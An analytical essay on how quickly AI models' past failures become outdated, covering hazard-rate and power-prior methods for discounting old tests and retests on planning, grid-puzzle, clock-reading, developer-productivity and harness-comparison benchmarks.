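METR reports that GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Whether GPT-5 could do a two-hour task therefore depended mostly on the task.

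An old failure removes some of that uncertainty and lowers the expected chance of success. Suppose GPT-5 fails a randomly chosen task from this pool five times, and that it succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks. There is then about a 97% chance that the task is one GPT-5 always fails, so the pool's average of roughly 50% no longer applies to it. People who remember a failure are usually thinking of a task from the harder part of the pool, and they will be too hopeful about it if they judge by average progress.

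The success rate on a task can also jump from 0%. Suppose a job has 20 steps and one wrong step ruins the result. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes the job correctly 12% of the time, and one that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes it correctly 82% of the time. A model version's weights don't change between releases, so the user sees no improvement for months and then a large one in a single day. Adding a tool to the software around the model, such as the ability to run code, can also cause a sudden improvement.

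The 14-month figure describes a group of similar tasks. If 20 out of 100 work today, 50 will work in 14 months, and most of the individual tasks may go straight from failing to working. If no task stops working, these numbers also give a half-life for the failures. In the first 14 months, 30 of the 80 failing tasks start working, which gives a half-life of about 20 months. In the next 14 months, 30 of the remaining 50 start working, which gives a half-life of about 10 months. If the doubling time is 89 days, the two half-lives are about 15 and 8 months.

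The hazard rate in METR's pool therefore rises as the models' horizon approaches the length of the task. The stubborn limitations described earlier lower the rate over time, because the failures that remain are increasingly the difficult ones. A constant λ is a compromise between these two effects, and a 12-month half-life is a defensible guess for software tasks near the current horizon. I know of no comparable figure for bookkeeping. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use, and reported similar exponential trends but very different horizons, so task length alone is a poor guide outside software.

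### Ways to discount old results

Someone with a longer record of tests could instead keep all the results and give the older ones less weight. The simplest way is to discount them at a fixed rate. If results lose half their weight every year, the office worker's five failures count as two and a half after one year. Their likelihood ratio of 0.24 is then raised to the power of one half, which gives 0.49. This lowers her starting estimate of 50% to 33%, well below the 60% that the ageing formula gave.

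The two estimates differ because only the ageing formula assumes progress. It assumes that limitations end and never return, so its estimate moves towards 100% as the failures get older. Discounting only gives the failures less weight, so her estimate moves back towards the 50% she started with. If she discounts, she should also choose a new starting probability for the new model. If she had started at 70%, the half-weighted failures would bring her to 53%. A fixed discount suits products that their makers change often and without notice, because the time elapsed is then the only guide to how much has changed.

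With a sliding window of, say, six months, results count fully until they are six months old and then don't count at all. This works well for a company that runs the same tests every night, since the window always contains plenty of results. It works badly for someone with a single old set of failures, because those results go from full weight to none overnight.

Statisticians who want to combine an old study with a new one often use a power prior, which Ibrahim and Chen introduced in 2000:

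prior for the new study ∝ (likelihood of the old data)^a0 × initial prior

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and a0 is a number between 0 and 1. Setting a0 to 0 discards the old data, and setting it to 1 gives them the same weight as the new data (*The scale transformed power prior for use with historical data*, 2021). With a0 = 0.1, twenty old failures count as about two, by the rule of thumb in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss* (2026).

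Ibrahim and Chen meant a0 to express how much the old and new data differ, so their method suits model releases better than a discount by age. A year-old failure still deserves full weight if the model snapshot hasn't changed, but one from last week deserves little if the maker has since replaced the model. *From priors to performance* (2026) describes a version with a separate a0 for each old data set, so a tester could discount results from the previous model version lightly and those from a two-year-old version heavily.

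The difficulty is choosing a0, the weight given to the old data. A tester can estimate it from the data, but *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022) reports that a standard way of doing so never gives old data full weight. The ordinary power prior also doesn't adjust for differences in how the two studies measured their results, so no choice of a0 will correct a faulty marking rule in the old test.

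Suppose a model failed a task 20 times a year ago, and its successor has now succeeded three times out of three. The methods give very different success rates:

| Method | The 20 old failures count as | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No discount | 20 | 13% |
| Half weight after a year | 10 | 23% |
| Power prior with a0 = 0.1 | 2 | 60% |
| Six-month window | 0 | 100% |

The first two answers are hard to believe. Twenty straight failures suggest a success rate below 14%, and at that rate three successes in a row would happen less than 0.3% of the time. Something almost certainly changed, and the old failures came from a different system. Three successes don't justify an estimate of 100% either, because a model with a success rate of 37% would get three out of three about 5% of the time.

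A model with sudden changes handles this case better. It assumes that nothing happens between releases, and that each release has some probability r of ending the limitation. After n releases:

P(able now) = 1 − (1 − P0) × (1 − r)^n

If a product gets four new model versions a year and half of limitations end within a year, r is about 16%. The office worker's estimate stays at 19% until a new version comes out, then rises to 32% after one release and 60% after four. She can also use a larger r for a major new model than for a minor revision. If she sees new results that the old system would hardly ever have produced, she concludes that the change has happened and stops counting the old failures. *From priors to performance* describes a related statistical method that combines a prior built on the old data with a vague prior and shifts the weights between them as new data come in.

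I think this is the right method for dated model versions, because improvements arrive with releases. It requires a record of which version produced each failure. When the maker changes the product without announcing it, the constant hazard rate is the best available substitute.

### The opposite mistake

Old failures become weaker evidence over time, but it is a mistake to conclude from this that a newer model can do the task. A 60% probability that the office worker's product can do the reconciliation still leaves a 40% probability that it can't.

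The chance that her next try succeeds is also lower than the 60% chance that the model is able to do the task. An able model succeeds on only 46% of tries with a newly written prompt, so her next try with a new prompt has about a 27% chance of working. With her old prompt the chance is about 21%, because a poor prompt may have caused the original failures. If the new prompt fails once, the probability that the model is able drops from 60% to 44%.

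Average success rates hide large differences between tasks, even within one company's work. OpenAI reports that agents working alone succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% that involved launching them, and 25% that involved writing code for the systems that serve its models. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November update, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. One Useful Thing's *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* (2026), which is enthusiastic about AI progress overall, describes AI as having gone from terrible to superhuman at solving mathematical problems in 30 months while remaining quite a bad long-form writer.

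The same rising graph would justify expecting success now if the old failure was in mathematics, but not if it was in writing long reports.

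## When the same test was repeated on newer models, what changed?

The most direct evidence about how long failures last comes from giving later models the same tests that earlier models failed. In one of the longest-running examples, Subbarao Kambhampati and his colleagues at Arizona State University have been giving language models the same planning problems since 2022.

### Stacking blocks

Solving a planning problem means finding a sequence of permitted actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. In Blocksworld, the group's main example, a hand moves one block at a time and can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it. One problem starts with a yellow block on an orange one and a red block on a blue one, and the goal is to have orange on red. The shortest plan is to put the yellow block on the table, then stack the orange block on the red one. GPT-4 also unnecessarily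 took the red block off the blue one, but its plan counted as correct because it reached the goal.

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) includes 600 of these problems and uses a program to check the answers. An instruction-following version of GPT-3 solved 6.8% of them, and GPT-4, released in March 2023, solved 34.3%.

The group also disguised the problems by replacing the names of the blocks and actions with misleading words. A conventional planning program treats the two versions as identical. A language model that had learned to plan should do about equally well on both, while one that relied on familiar phrases about blocks should do worse on the disguised version. By the summer of 2024 the best model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of the ordinary problems, but no model had solved even 5% of the disguised ones. GPT-4 solved only 10% of the disguised problems when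 the prompt included a translation of the disguised words.

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, one of the first models trained to work through a long series of intermediate steps before answering. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) tested it about a week later in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* It solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. They also made a new disguise from random strings, in case o1-preview had seen the published one during training. It solved 37.3% of the problems in the new disguise, while earlier models had solved none.

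They then gave o1-preview 110 problems that needed at least 20 steps, and its success rate fell to 23.6%. They also changed 100 problems so that no plan could reach the goal. The model recognised 27 of them as impossible but produced a full plan for 54. Running it cost about $42 per 100 problems, compared with $0.65 for GPT-4o, while a conventional planner solved every problem in the original set in a fraction of a second on a personal computer. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024), a fuller study, found the same pattern in a second kind of problem, moving packages by truck and plane, where the success rate was 94% in ordinary words and 52% when the wording was disguised.

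Someone who tried the disguised problems on every major release from early 2023 to August 2024 would have seen almost nothing but failures. By the reasoning of the previous section, they should have lowered their estimate of the hazard rate each time and ended up expecting the next release to fail too. But the next important release solved half the problems. A run of failed retests is good evidence that the usual sort of upgrade doesn't help, but much weaker evidence about a model trained in a new way.

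### From GPT-3.5 to Gemini 3.1 Pro

A Blocksworld task with five blocks is small. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) created 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. Their largest Blocksworld task has 477 blocks. Each model received a formal description of the task, two solved examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes to avoid. It had no tools, and a separate program checked every plan. For comparison, Corrêa and colleagues ran conventional planners with 30 minutes per task. They later added a 2026 model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, to the study.

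| Model or planner | Tasks solved, ordinary names | Tasks solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (conventional, a common baseline) | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu (conventional, a 2023 competition winner) | 234 | 234 |

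The claim that language models can't plan was a reasonable summary in 2023. For this kind of planning it is now false.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over the competition winner, Scorpion Maidu, is less solid. It comes from two domains with repetitive plans, making sandwiches and tightening nuts, where Gemini solved 89 tasks and Scorpion Maidu 53. In the other six domains, Scorpion Maidu solved more tasks, 181 to 156. Corrêa and colleagues also accepted any valid plan, however long. They say conventional planners are still far better at finding the shortest plan and use far less energy.

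Memorisation explains little of the result. Gemini's reasoning text shows that it often recognised four of the domains despite their random names, which could have helped it. But it never recognised the other four, and it still solved 134 of their tasks under random names, compared with 141 under the ordinary names.

Some models now seem able to solve nearly all of PlanBench. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave models samples of 50 problems from four PlanBench problem sets. Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller and cheaper model than Gemini 3 Pro, solved 97% to 99% of the problems in each set, including 97% of the disguised Blocksworld problems. GPT-5.4 solved only 7% to 49%.

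GPT-5.4 probably doesn't lack the ability, because OpenAI's older and smaller GPT-5-mini averaged 77% on the same sets. GPT-5.4 may have scored low because it ran with little or no reasoning. The marking may also have lowered its score, since another language model compared each answer with a reference plan, and a valid plan can differ from the reference. When La Malfa and colleagues had GPT-5.4 translate the problems for a conventional planner instead of solving them itself, it succeeded on 90% to 100% of them. So in 2026 a recent model could still fail a test that other models had practically solved.

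Doing well on these problems also doesn't mean a model will do well on every planning task. *PlanBench-XL* (2026), which tests whether an agent can find and combine the right tools in a very large collection, reports 77% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 52% for GPT-5.4. *MindTopo* (2026) uses puzzles about topology, or how things connect to and enclose one another. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had kept up with competition winners, succeeded on its planning tasks 4.2% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, succeeded 49.8% of the time. On the easy level, GPT-6 Astra scored 82% and people scored 99.9%.

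### Coloured grids

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% in May 2025. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 84.6% by February 2026, and the best score was 92.5% by July 2026.

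If the later models also solved everything that o3 had solved, the half-life of the failures was about three and a half months until February and about five months after that. The cost per puzzle also fell, from $13.62 for Gemini 3 Deep Think's score to $1.87 for GPT-5.5, which later scored 85.0%.

### METR's developer trials

The best-known negative result about AI in ordinary work came from METR, which measured how long experienced open-source developers took to do their own tasks. The developers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Between February and June 2025, tasks took 19% longer when developers were allowed to use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

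METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones (METR, 2026). For the returning developers, AI now reduced task time by 18%, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the new developers, the reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. Both intervals include zero, so neither result on its own shows that AI saved time.

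METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it calls its data "only very weak evidence for the size of this increase". The main problem is that many developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had not submitted tasks they didn't want to do without it. One told METR that he avoided submitting work that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without.

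Suppose, for example, that a developer's tasks all take the same time without AI, and that AI halves the time for a quarter of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI then saves 12.5% of the developer's time. If the developer keeps half of the tasks that AI would speed up out of the trial, the trial will find a saving of only about 7%.

Other changes made the results harder to interpret. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who took part. Some developers did other work while an AI agent was running, so they couldn't say how long a task had taken. Some were less likely to finish tasks when they weren't allowed to use AI, and one finished none of those tasks.

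The early result is still a fair description of those developers with the tools of early 2025, but it is poor evidence about the tools they had a year later. METR struggled to get better evidence, partly because the tools had become too useful for people to give up. Other old trials of people working with AI will be hard to repeat for the same reason, since they need participants who are willing to work without it. Benchmarks don't have this problem because they can be run unchanged on a new model.

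### Telling the time

Reading an analogue clock became a popular example of a task AI couldn't do. In September 2025 Alek Safar released ClockBench, a set of 180 clock faces, which he tested on eleven models and five people. The people read 89.1% of the clocks correctly. The Decoder reported that the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 13.3% and GPT-5 scored 8.4%, and that changing the amount of reasoning didn't help much.

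The top score on a later leaderboard, ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, was 39.4%. Stanford HAI (2026), Stanford University's AI institute, put the top score at about 50% and contrasted it with another model's gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Illingworth (2026) reports in *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* that by September 2026 the best model read 66.7% of the clocks.

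A small part of this rise may come from changes to the test or from rerunning it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, has 18.9% on the later leaderboard. But most of it must be real progress, and the failure turns out to have been less stubborn than its reputation. Half-lives make it possible to compare it with the others:

| Test | Earlier score | Later score | Months between | Half-life of the failures |
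|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, ordinary words | 34.3% | 97.8% | 18 | 4 months |
| Blocksworld, disguised | 4.3% | 52.8% | 18 | 18 months |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3.0% | 92.5% | 14 | 4 months |
| ClockBench | 13.3% | 66.7% | 12 | 9 months |

The Blocksworld rows run from GPT-4's release to o1-preview's. These are rough averages that depend heavily on when the measurement ends. If the second row stopped one month earlier, it would show no progress. The later scores also come from the best model tested, and a person who uses a cheaper product will usually wait longer for the same improvement. Even so, failures at reading clocks have been ending faster than the 12-month half-life suggested earlier for software tasks.

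Models that reason at length did better at planning but had no such advantage at reading clocks. On the later ClockBench leaderboard, the version of Alibaba's Qwen 3-VL that answers directly scored 39.4%, while the version that reasons first scored 14.4%. GPT-5 Chat scored 32.8%, and GPT-5 with a high reasoning setting scored 11.1%. If a model misreads the position of the hands, reasoning for longer may still produce the wrong time.

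Skewed training data is a plausible cause. Popular Science's *Why does AI suck at making clocks?* explains that advertisers usually set watches to 10:10 because it looks attractive. Photographs of clocks therefore rarely show other times. *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (2025) reports that an older Qwen model answered "10:10" for 73% of real clock photographs, whatever time they showed. The model gave the same answer for about half of the artificial images of clocks.

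### Nearly right

Current models also fail tasks when one mistake spoils mostly correct work. Rox, which sells AI software to sales teams, tested 49 models on 36 sales tasks. Most of the leading models scored 85% to 91% on average but fully completed only about 30% of the tasks, according to EconoTimes' *Rox’s Revenue Bench Finds Leading AI Models Fully Complete Only About 30%* (2026). If a task had nine or ten separate requirements and a model met each one 88% of the time, it would meet them all about 30% of the time.

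Surge AI's *DAYJOB* sets a similar standard for accounting. It gives agents 50 professional tax assignments with 1,789 files, and an attempt passes only if it earns at least 95% of the marks. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passes 10.8% of the time. Rox and Surge AI both have a commercial interest in showing that general-purpose models fall short. These are also first results, so they can't show whether the failures will last.

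Naam reads OpenAI's records of its own research work as showing that the 80% time horizon stayed near 15 minutes from January to July 2026. This is compatible with the rise in OpenAI's success rate on longer tasks, because a model can complete many more long tasks without becoming reliable on short ones.

### Rodney Brooks's case for patience

The roboticist Rodney Brooks thinks people generally expect too much too soon from new technology. Unlike many sceptics, he attaches dates to his predictions. He published a list of them on 1 January 2018 and has been scoring them in public since.

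In *Does until it doesn’t and doesn’t until it does*, Brooks (2026) argues from the history of steam power. Mines began using steam engines at scale in 1712 to pump out water. It took another 57 years for an improved design to make engines efficient enough to drive factories, and steamships could not carry cargo across an ocean at a profit until about 1838. The steam turbine followed in 1884 and still generates much of the world's electricity. But by about 1900 steam had stopped being the best solution to new problems. It lost out to other ways of powering cars and was no use for aeroplanes.

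He concludes that neural networks and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) have had many successes but may stop producing them, as steam power did, and no one knows when. He also concludes that researchers should start work on replacements now, because these will take decades to become practical.

The planning results partly support the first lesson. Larger models of the old kind made almost no progress on disguised problems, and further progress required a different training method. But that progress came about two years after PlanBench appeared. Reinforcement learning had already been developed for decades, so OpenAI could apply it to language models quickly. Brooks counts the decades from a technology's invention, and someone who saw a model fail last year can't know how many of them have already passed.

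Brooks also doesn't say which tasks current methods will never manage, and he says himself that things don't work until they do. His essay is a good reason not to assume that every limitation will end soon, but it gives little reason to assume that newer models still fail a particular test because older ones did.

### Do the slow cases have anything in common?

Karpathy saw the biggest gains where a computer can check the answers, because developers can then train a model on millions of problems without paying anyone to mark them. Planning and ARC-AGI-2 fit this pattern. But disguised Blocksworld is as easy to check as the ordinary version, and models kept failing it for far longer. Reading clocks is another exception, since a simple program can draw any number of clocks and record the right time for each. Checkable answers make this training possible, but developers still have to do it.

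Developers' attention is therefore a natural second candidate. Clock reading improved a great deal in the year after ClockBench drew notice to it, as we would expect if companies had started working on it. But the same models were also getting better at many other things, so the timing is weak evidence that attention was the cause. Companies rarely publish what they train for, and improvement on a task doesn't by itself show that developers paid attention to it. Someone outside the companies can use attention as a mark only when there is separate evidence of it, such as a developer reporting the benchmark in its announcements.

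When a model fails because it lacks a tool or input, the cause is easier to identify, and fixing it often doesn't require waiting for a new model. *Can Machines Think Redux*, an essay by an AI sceptic, retests models on listing the Super Bowls whose winning score was a prime number, a task every model had failed eleven months earlier. Models now usually get it right by writing a short program to sort the scores. GPT-5.4's PlanBench results with a conventional planner show the same effect on a larger scale.

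Adding a picture to the prompt can also help. Cazzaniga (2026), in *It's Always 10:10*, asked image generators to draw three clocks showing 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20. The 20 current models got all three right in 34% of images when the prompt gave the times in digits. Describing the hands' positions in words did no better, at 30%, but adding a drawn reference dial to that description raised the figure to 75%. A drawing to follow may make the task easier, but that probably doesn't matter to a user who wants a picture of a clock. Someone who had only tried rewording the prompt would have concluded that the models couldn't do the task.

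This mark doesn't explain everything either. Corrêa and colleagues gave their models no tools, and the scores still rose from 0 to 245. When a model reads a clock, all the information it needs is in the photograph.

Among these cases, a demand for near-perfect work is the most convincing sign that a failure will be slow to go away, because the calculation for the 20-step job applies to any long task that one mistake can ruin. The slow growth of OpenAI's 80% horizon fits this too. But a high standard slows progress less if the model can check its own work. Some of the plans that models now produce in Corrêa and colleagues' study have more than 200 steps, every one of which has to be valid. The rules of Blocksworld define exactly what counts as a mistake, whereas a client's tax records don't.

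Progress in physical work is harder to judge because none of these studies repeats a physical test on successive models. There are good reasons to expect it to be slower, since each attempt takes a robot real time and a mistake can hurt someone. The Deccan Herald reports that Brooks wouldn't go within three feet of a humanoid robot, because the powerful machinery it needs to be useful makes it dangerous when it falls over. A better language model wouldn't remove that danger.

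The office worker's reconciliation shares some features with both groups. Comparing two lists is easy to check, and a model that can run code may do it at once. Deciding whether two differently described entries are the same payment is closer to the tax assignments, and she needs the whole list to be right. She has good reason to expect a better result if her product couldn't run code when she tested it and can now, but less if the old lists failed because of a few ambiguous entries.

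### How failures become famous

All of these cases come from a biased sample. People build new benchmarks from problems that models can't yet solve, so the first scores are low by design and have little room to fall. If a benchmark becomes well known, developers have a reason to work on it. Failures on well-known benchmarks will therefore tend to end sooner than failures on similar tasks that nobody measures, and the half-lives of about four months for ordinary Blocksworld and ARC-AGI-2 are probably too short for failures in office work.

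Once models do well on a benchmark, the people who build benchmarks make harder tests. Kambhampati's group added longer and impossible problems after o1-preview. ARC Prize, which makes ARC-AGI-2, has a third version, and OpenAI quotes an ARC Prize representative calling GPT-6 Astra "a meaningful step change" on it. Harder tests are sensible for measuring new models, but they mean that the newest benchmarks make AI look weak.

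Sceptics can also do this without meaning to, by replacing solved examples with unsolved ones. Anyone who keeps doing so will always have a fresh list of failures, however quickly the old ones disappear. The writer who posed the Super Bowl question had another test, drawing a third-quarter moon, which image generators still usually failed after eleven months. But most of the writer's new essay is about two other tests that models fail now. An enthusiast who remembers only the failures that ended makes the opposite mistake.

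A famous failure can also disappear without much change in the general ability. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026), GPT-4.1 solved 92% of a set of ordinary Blocksworld puzzles, far more than GPT-4 had managed on PlanBench, but only 18% when the names were disguised. Testing only the well-known version would have suggested that the old limitation was gone. Similarly, Fu, González and colleagues (2025) found in *Have Multimodal Large Language Models (MLLMs) Really Learned to Tell the Time* that models were getting better at reading clocks, but that the improvement didn't generalise well to unfamiliar ones.

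Even if developers don't cheat, a newer model can answer a famous question correctly because it trained on online discussions of the answer. A fair retest therefore needs new examples of the same task, with different numbers and names, as well as the original question. It should also include every task on the old list, because the tester's expectations can bias the choice of which ones to repeat.

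The twelve bookkeeping tasks that the office worker's firm wrote down are in one way better evidence than any famous benchmark. The firm chose them because it needed the work done, and AI companies have probably never heard of them.

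## Did the model change, or the product around it?

Suppose the office worker's firm retries its twelve bookkeeping tasks and the product now completes five of them. The product may have received a new model, a new wrapper or both since the last test. If the new model made the difference, other products built on it have probably improved too. If the new wrapper did, a competitor's product might have offered the same improvement months earlier, and the firm could lose the improvement the next time the product's maker changes the wrapper.

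### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, and the score depends on how many actions the player uses compared with people. On 3 September 2026 ARC Prize published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same unpublished games, 62.7% and 99.9%.

A game can take hundreds of actions, so the model's performance depends heavily on how much of its earlier work it can see when it chooses the next one. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that in the Standard harness, which produced the 62.7%, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses the older part of the conversation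 when it grows long (OpenAI calls this compaction).

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two published scores come from different reasoning settings, but the gap is nearly as wide when both runs use the maximum setting. Astra also did far better in the adapter with reasoning switched off than in the Standard harness with maximum reasoning. With reasoning off, there should be little private reasoning to keep, so the fuller record of the game probably accounts for most of the improvement. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the 62.7% run.

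OpenAI had seen the same thing in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

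ARC Prize treats the Standard harness as the like-for-like test because it gives every company's model the same minimal interface. It also thinks a future general AI should be able to win under those conditions. OpenAI recommends testing models with the settings its own products use. That advice serves OpenAI's interests, but it also makes sense for anyone who wants to know what ChatGPT or OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can do. A shared harness also puts some models at a greater disadvantage than others, because a model trained to rely on its earlier reasoning loses more when the harness discards that reasoning.

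A comparison between two models has to use the same harness for both. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from a different harness, Standard. Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, so the new model accounts for 55 points of the gap and the change of harness for the other 37. If Sol's score on the unpublished games rose by the same factor (38.3 ÷ 13.3, or about 2.9), it would go from 7.8% to about 22%. That is still a poor result, but the test software caused much of what looked like a limit of the model in July.

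### One model in several harnesses

Larger comparisons suggest that the harness also affects scores on other benchmarks, though less than on ARC-AGI-3, perhaps because that benchmark's games depend so heavily on memory. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran 9 models on 9 benchmarks, 21,730 runs in all, and tried some benchmarks with more than one harness. A harness built for the benchmark beat a general-purpose one in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench and in 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified.

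On that second benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in the specialised harness and 34% in the general one, while GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%, according to leaderboard figures quoted in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026). The paper adds that different teams built the public harnesses with different budgets, so these figures can't show which component made the difference.

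Kapoor and colleagues also used a language model to read the logs of 1,634 runs. In roughly 40% of the failed tasks, the agent had run into an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file. Some of those agents might have failed anyway, but a score of zero doesn't distinguish agents that met an obstacle from agents that simply got the answer wrong.

*Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) paired five newer models with four harnesses on three benchmarks. The results below are for 63 hard command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.

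| Model | OpenHands | DeepSeek Harness | PI | openJiuwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57% | 35% | 30% | 41% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49% | 52% | 60% | 54% |
| GLM-5.3 | 41% | 43% | 32% | 41% |
| Kimi K3 | 11% | 17% | 11% | 29% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3% | 10% | 6% | 8% |

Claude Opus 5 looks a little better than GPT-6 Astra at this work when both run in OpenHands, but Astra looks twice as good when both run in PI. Li and colleagues counted only one run per task, so Claude's five-task lead in OpenHands could easily be chance. But its drop from 36 solved tasks in OpenHands to 19 in PI is too large to dismiss as chance.

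They also found out how some of these failures happened. In one task from another benchmark, Kimi K3 had to move a text box in an image. It wrote a command for the image editor GIMP but left out the instruction to quit, so GIMP kept waiting for more input. PI sets no time limit on commands by default, and Kimi hadn't set one either, so the run hung until the 40-minute deadline and scored zero. Under openJiuwen, Kimi made the same mistake, but that harness stopped the command after five minutes and reported a timeout. Kimi then worked out what was wrong, found that GIMP had already saved the image, checked it and passed. The failure under PI is no evidence about whether Kimi can recover from such an error, because Kimi never received a report of the error there.

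Other studies find that the harness has little effect on how well models perform. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared METR's own harnesses with the ones that Anthropic and OpenAI sell to programmers, and resampled the results many times to allow for chance. Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, than in a very simple METR harness in 50.7% of the resamples, which is almost a tie. GPT-5 did better in OpenAI's Codex than in METR's harness in only 14.5%. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested three models on AI research tasks and found that the best score from three attempts changed by at most 0.035 between harnesses. On investment-banking tasks, *BankerToolBench* (2026) found that the harness had a modest effect on quality and a large one on running time.

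The METR result differs from the one on CORE-Bench, where the same Claude Opus 4.5 scored nearly twice as high in Claude Code as in the maintainers' older harness. The likely reason is that each comparison used a different baseline harness. METR's was simple but had what the model needed, while CORE-Bench's apparently hindered the model. A harness seems to matter most when it lacks something the task depends on, such as a record of earlier steps or an error message. Two harnesses that both supply the basics may produce very similar scores.

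An old failure is worth retesting in a new harness if the log shows a hung command, a lost file or a conversation cut short. A new harness is less likely to help if the old one worked properly and the model reasoned to a wrong answer.

### One name, several systems

Unlike the people in these studies, users of an app often don't know which model they are running. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT automatically chose between a fast model and a slower one that reasons at length. Two people could ask ChatGPT the same question on the same afternoon and get answers from different models. Today's voice mode similarly passes hard questions to a model in the background.

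Developers who pay for direct access through an API (an interface for programs) have more control, but they can't be sure that a name always refers to the same model either. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers swap the weights behind an unchanged name without notice. Resellers may also serve a compressed copy of a model, with its weights stored less precisely. Li and colleagues tried to rule this out by using only the servers of each model's own maker. But DeepSeek V4 Pro does not accept images, so a different DeepSeek model handled them in four tasks of one configuration.

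A study that asked chatbots the same questions every day for 29 days, *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026), probably caught such a change in Claude. Claude Sonnet 5 usually gave January 2026 as its knowledge cutoff, but on six days in September it gave the end of August instead. Models are unreliable about their own cutoffs, but on exactly those days its comments were also about 16% longer and it gave a score of zero about twice as often. The study concludes that Anthropic's app was probably serving a different model or configuration under the same name. The main scores hardly changed, so a user who looked only at those would have missed it.

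The same model can also appear in two products with different software around it. On a leaderboard run by Snorkel AI, a company that sells data for AI development, GPT-6 Astra built 16 of 101 financial spreadsheets correctly in Codex (15.8%) and 8 in ChatGPT (7.9%). A gap of that size would occur by chance about 8% of the time, so it is weak evidence at most that the product made a difference.

Even a full model name can cover more than one set of weights. The UK AI Security Institute tested two checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a cyber range, a simulated network for the model to break into. One checkpoint finished the range in 3 of 10 runs and the other in 6 of 10. These are too few runs to show that one is more capable, because a gap at least this wide would appear about 37% of the time if both had the same success rate. The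 institute would need about 42 runs of each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between success rates of 30% and 60%.

### Why successes expire too

Any change that can turn a failure into a success can also do the reverse. Anthropic has published two unusually detailed accounts of how this happened in its own products.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults in the systems that run its models, which made answers worse even though the models' weights hadn't changed. From 5 August 2025, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for much longer texts. This affected 0.8% of requests at first, but after a routine change to how the company distributed traffic, it affected 16% in the worst hour. A second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and a third could make the software discard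 the most probable next fragment of text.

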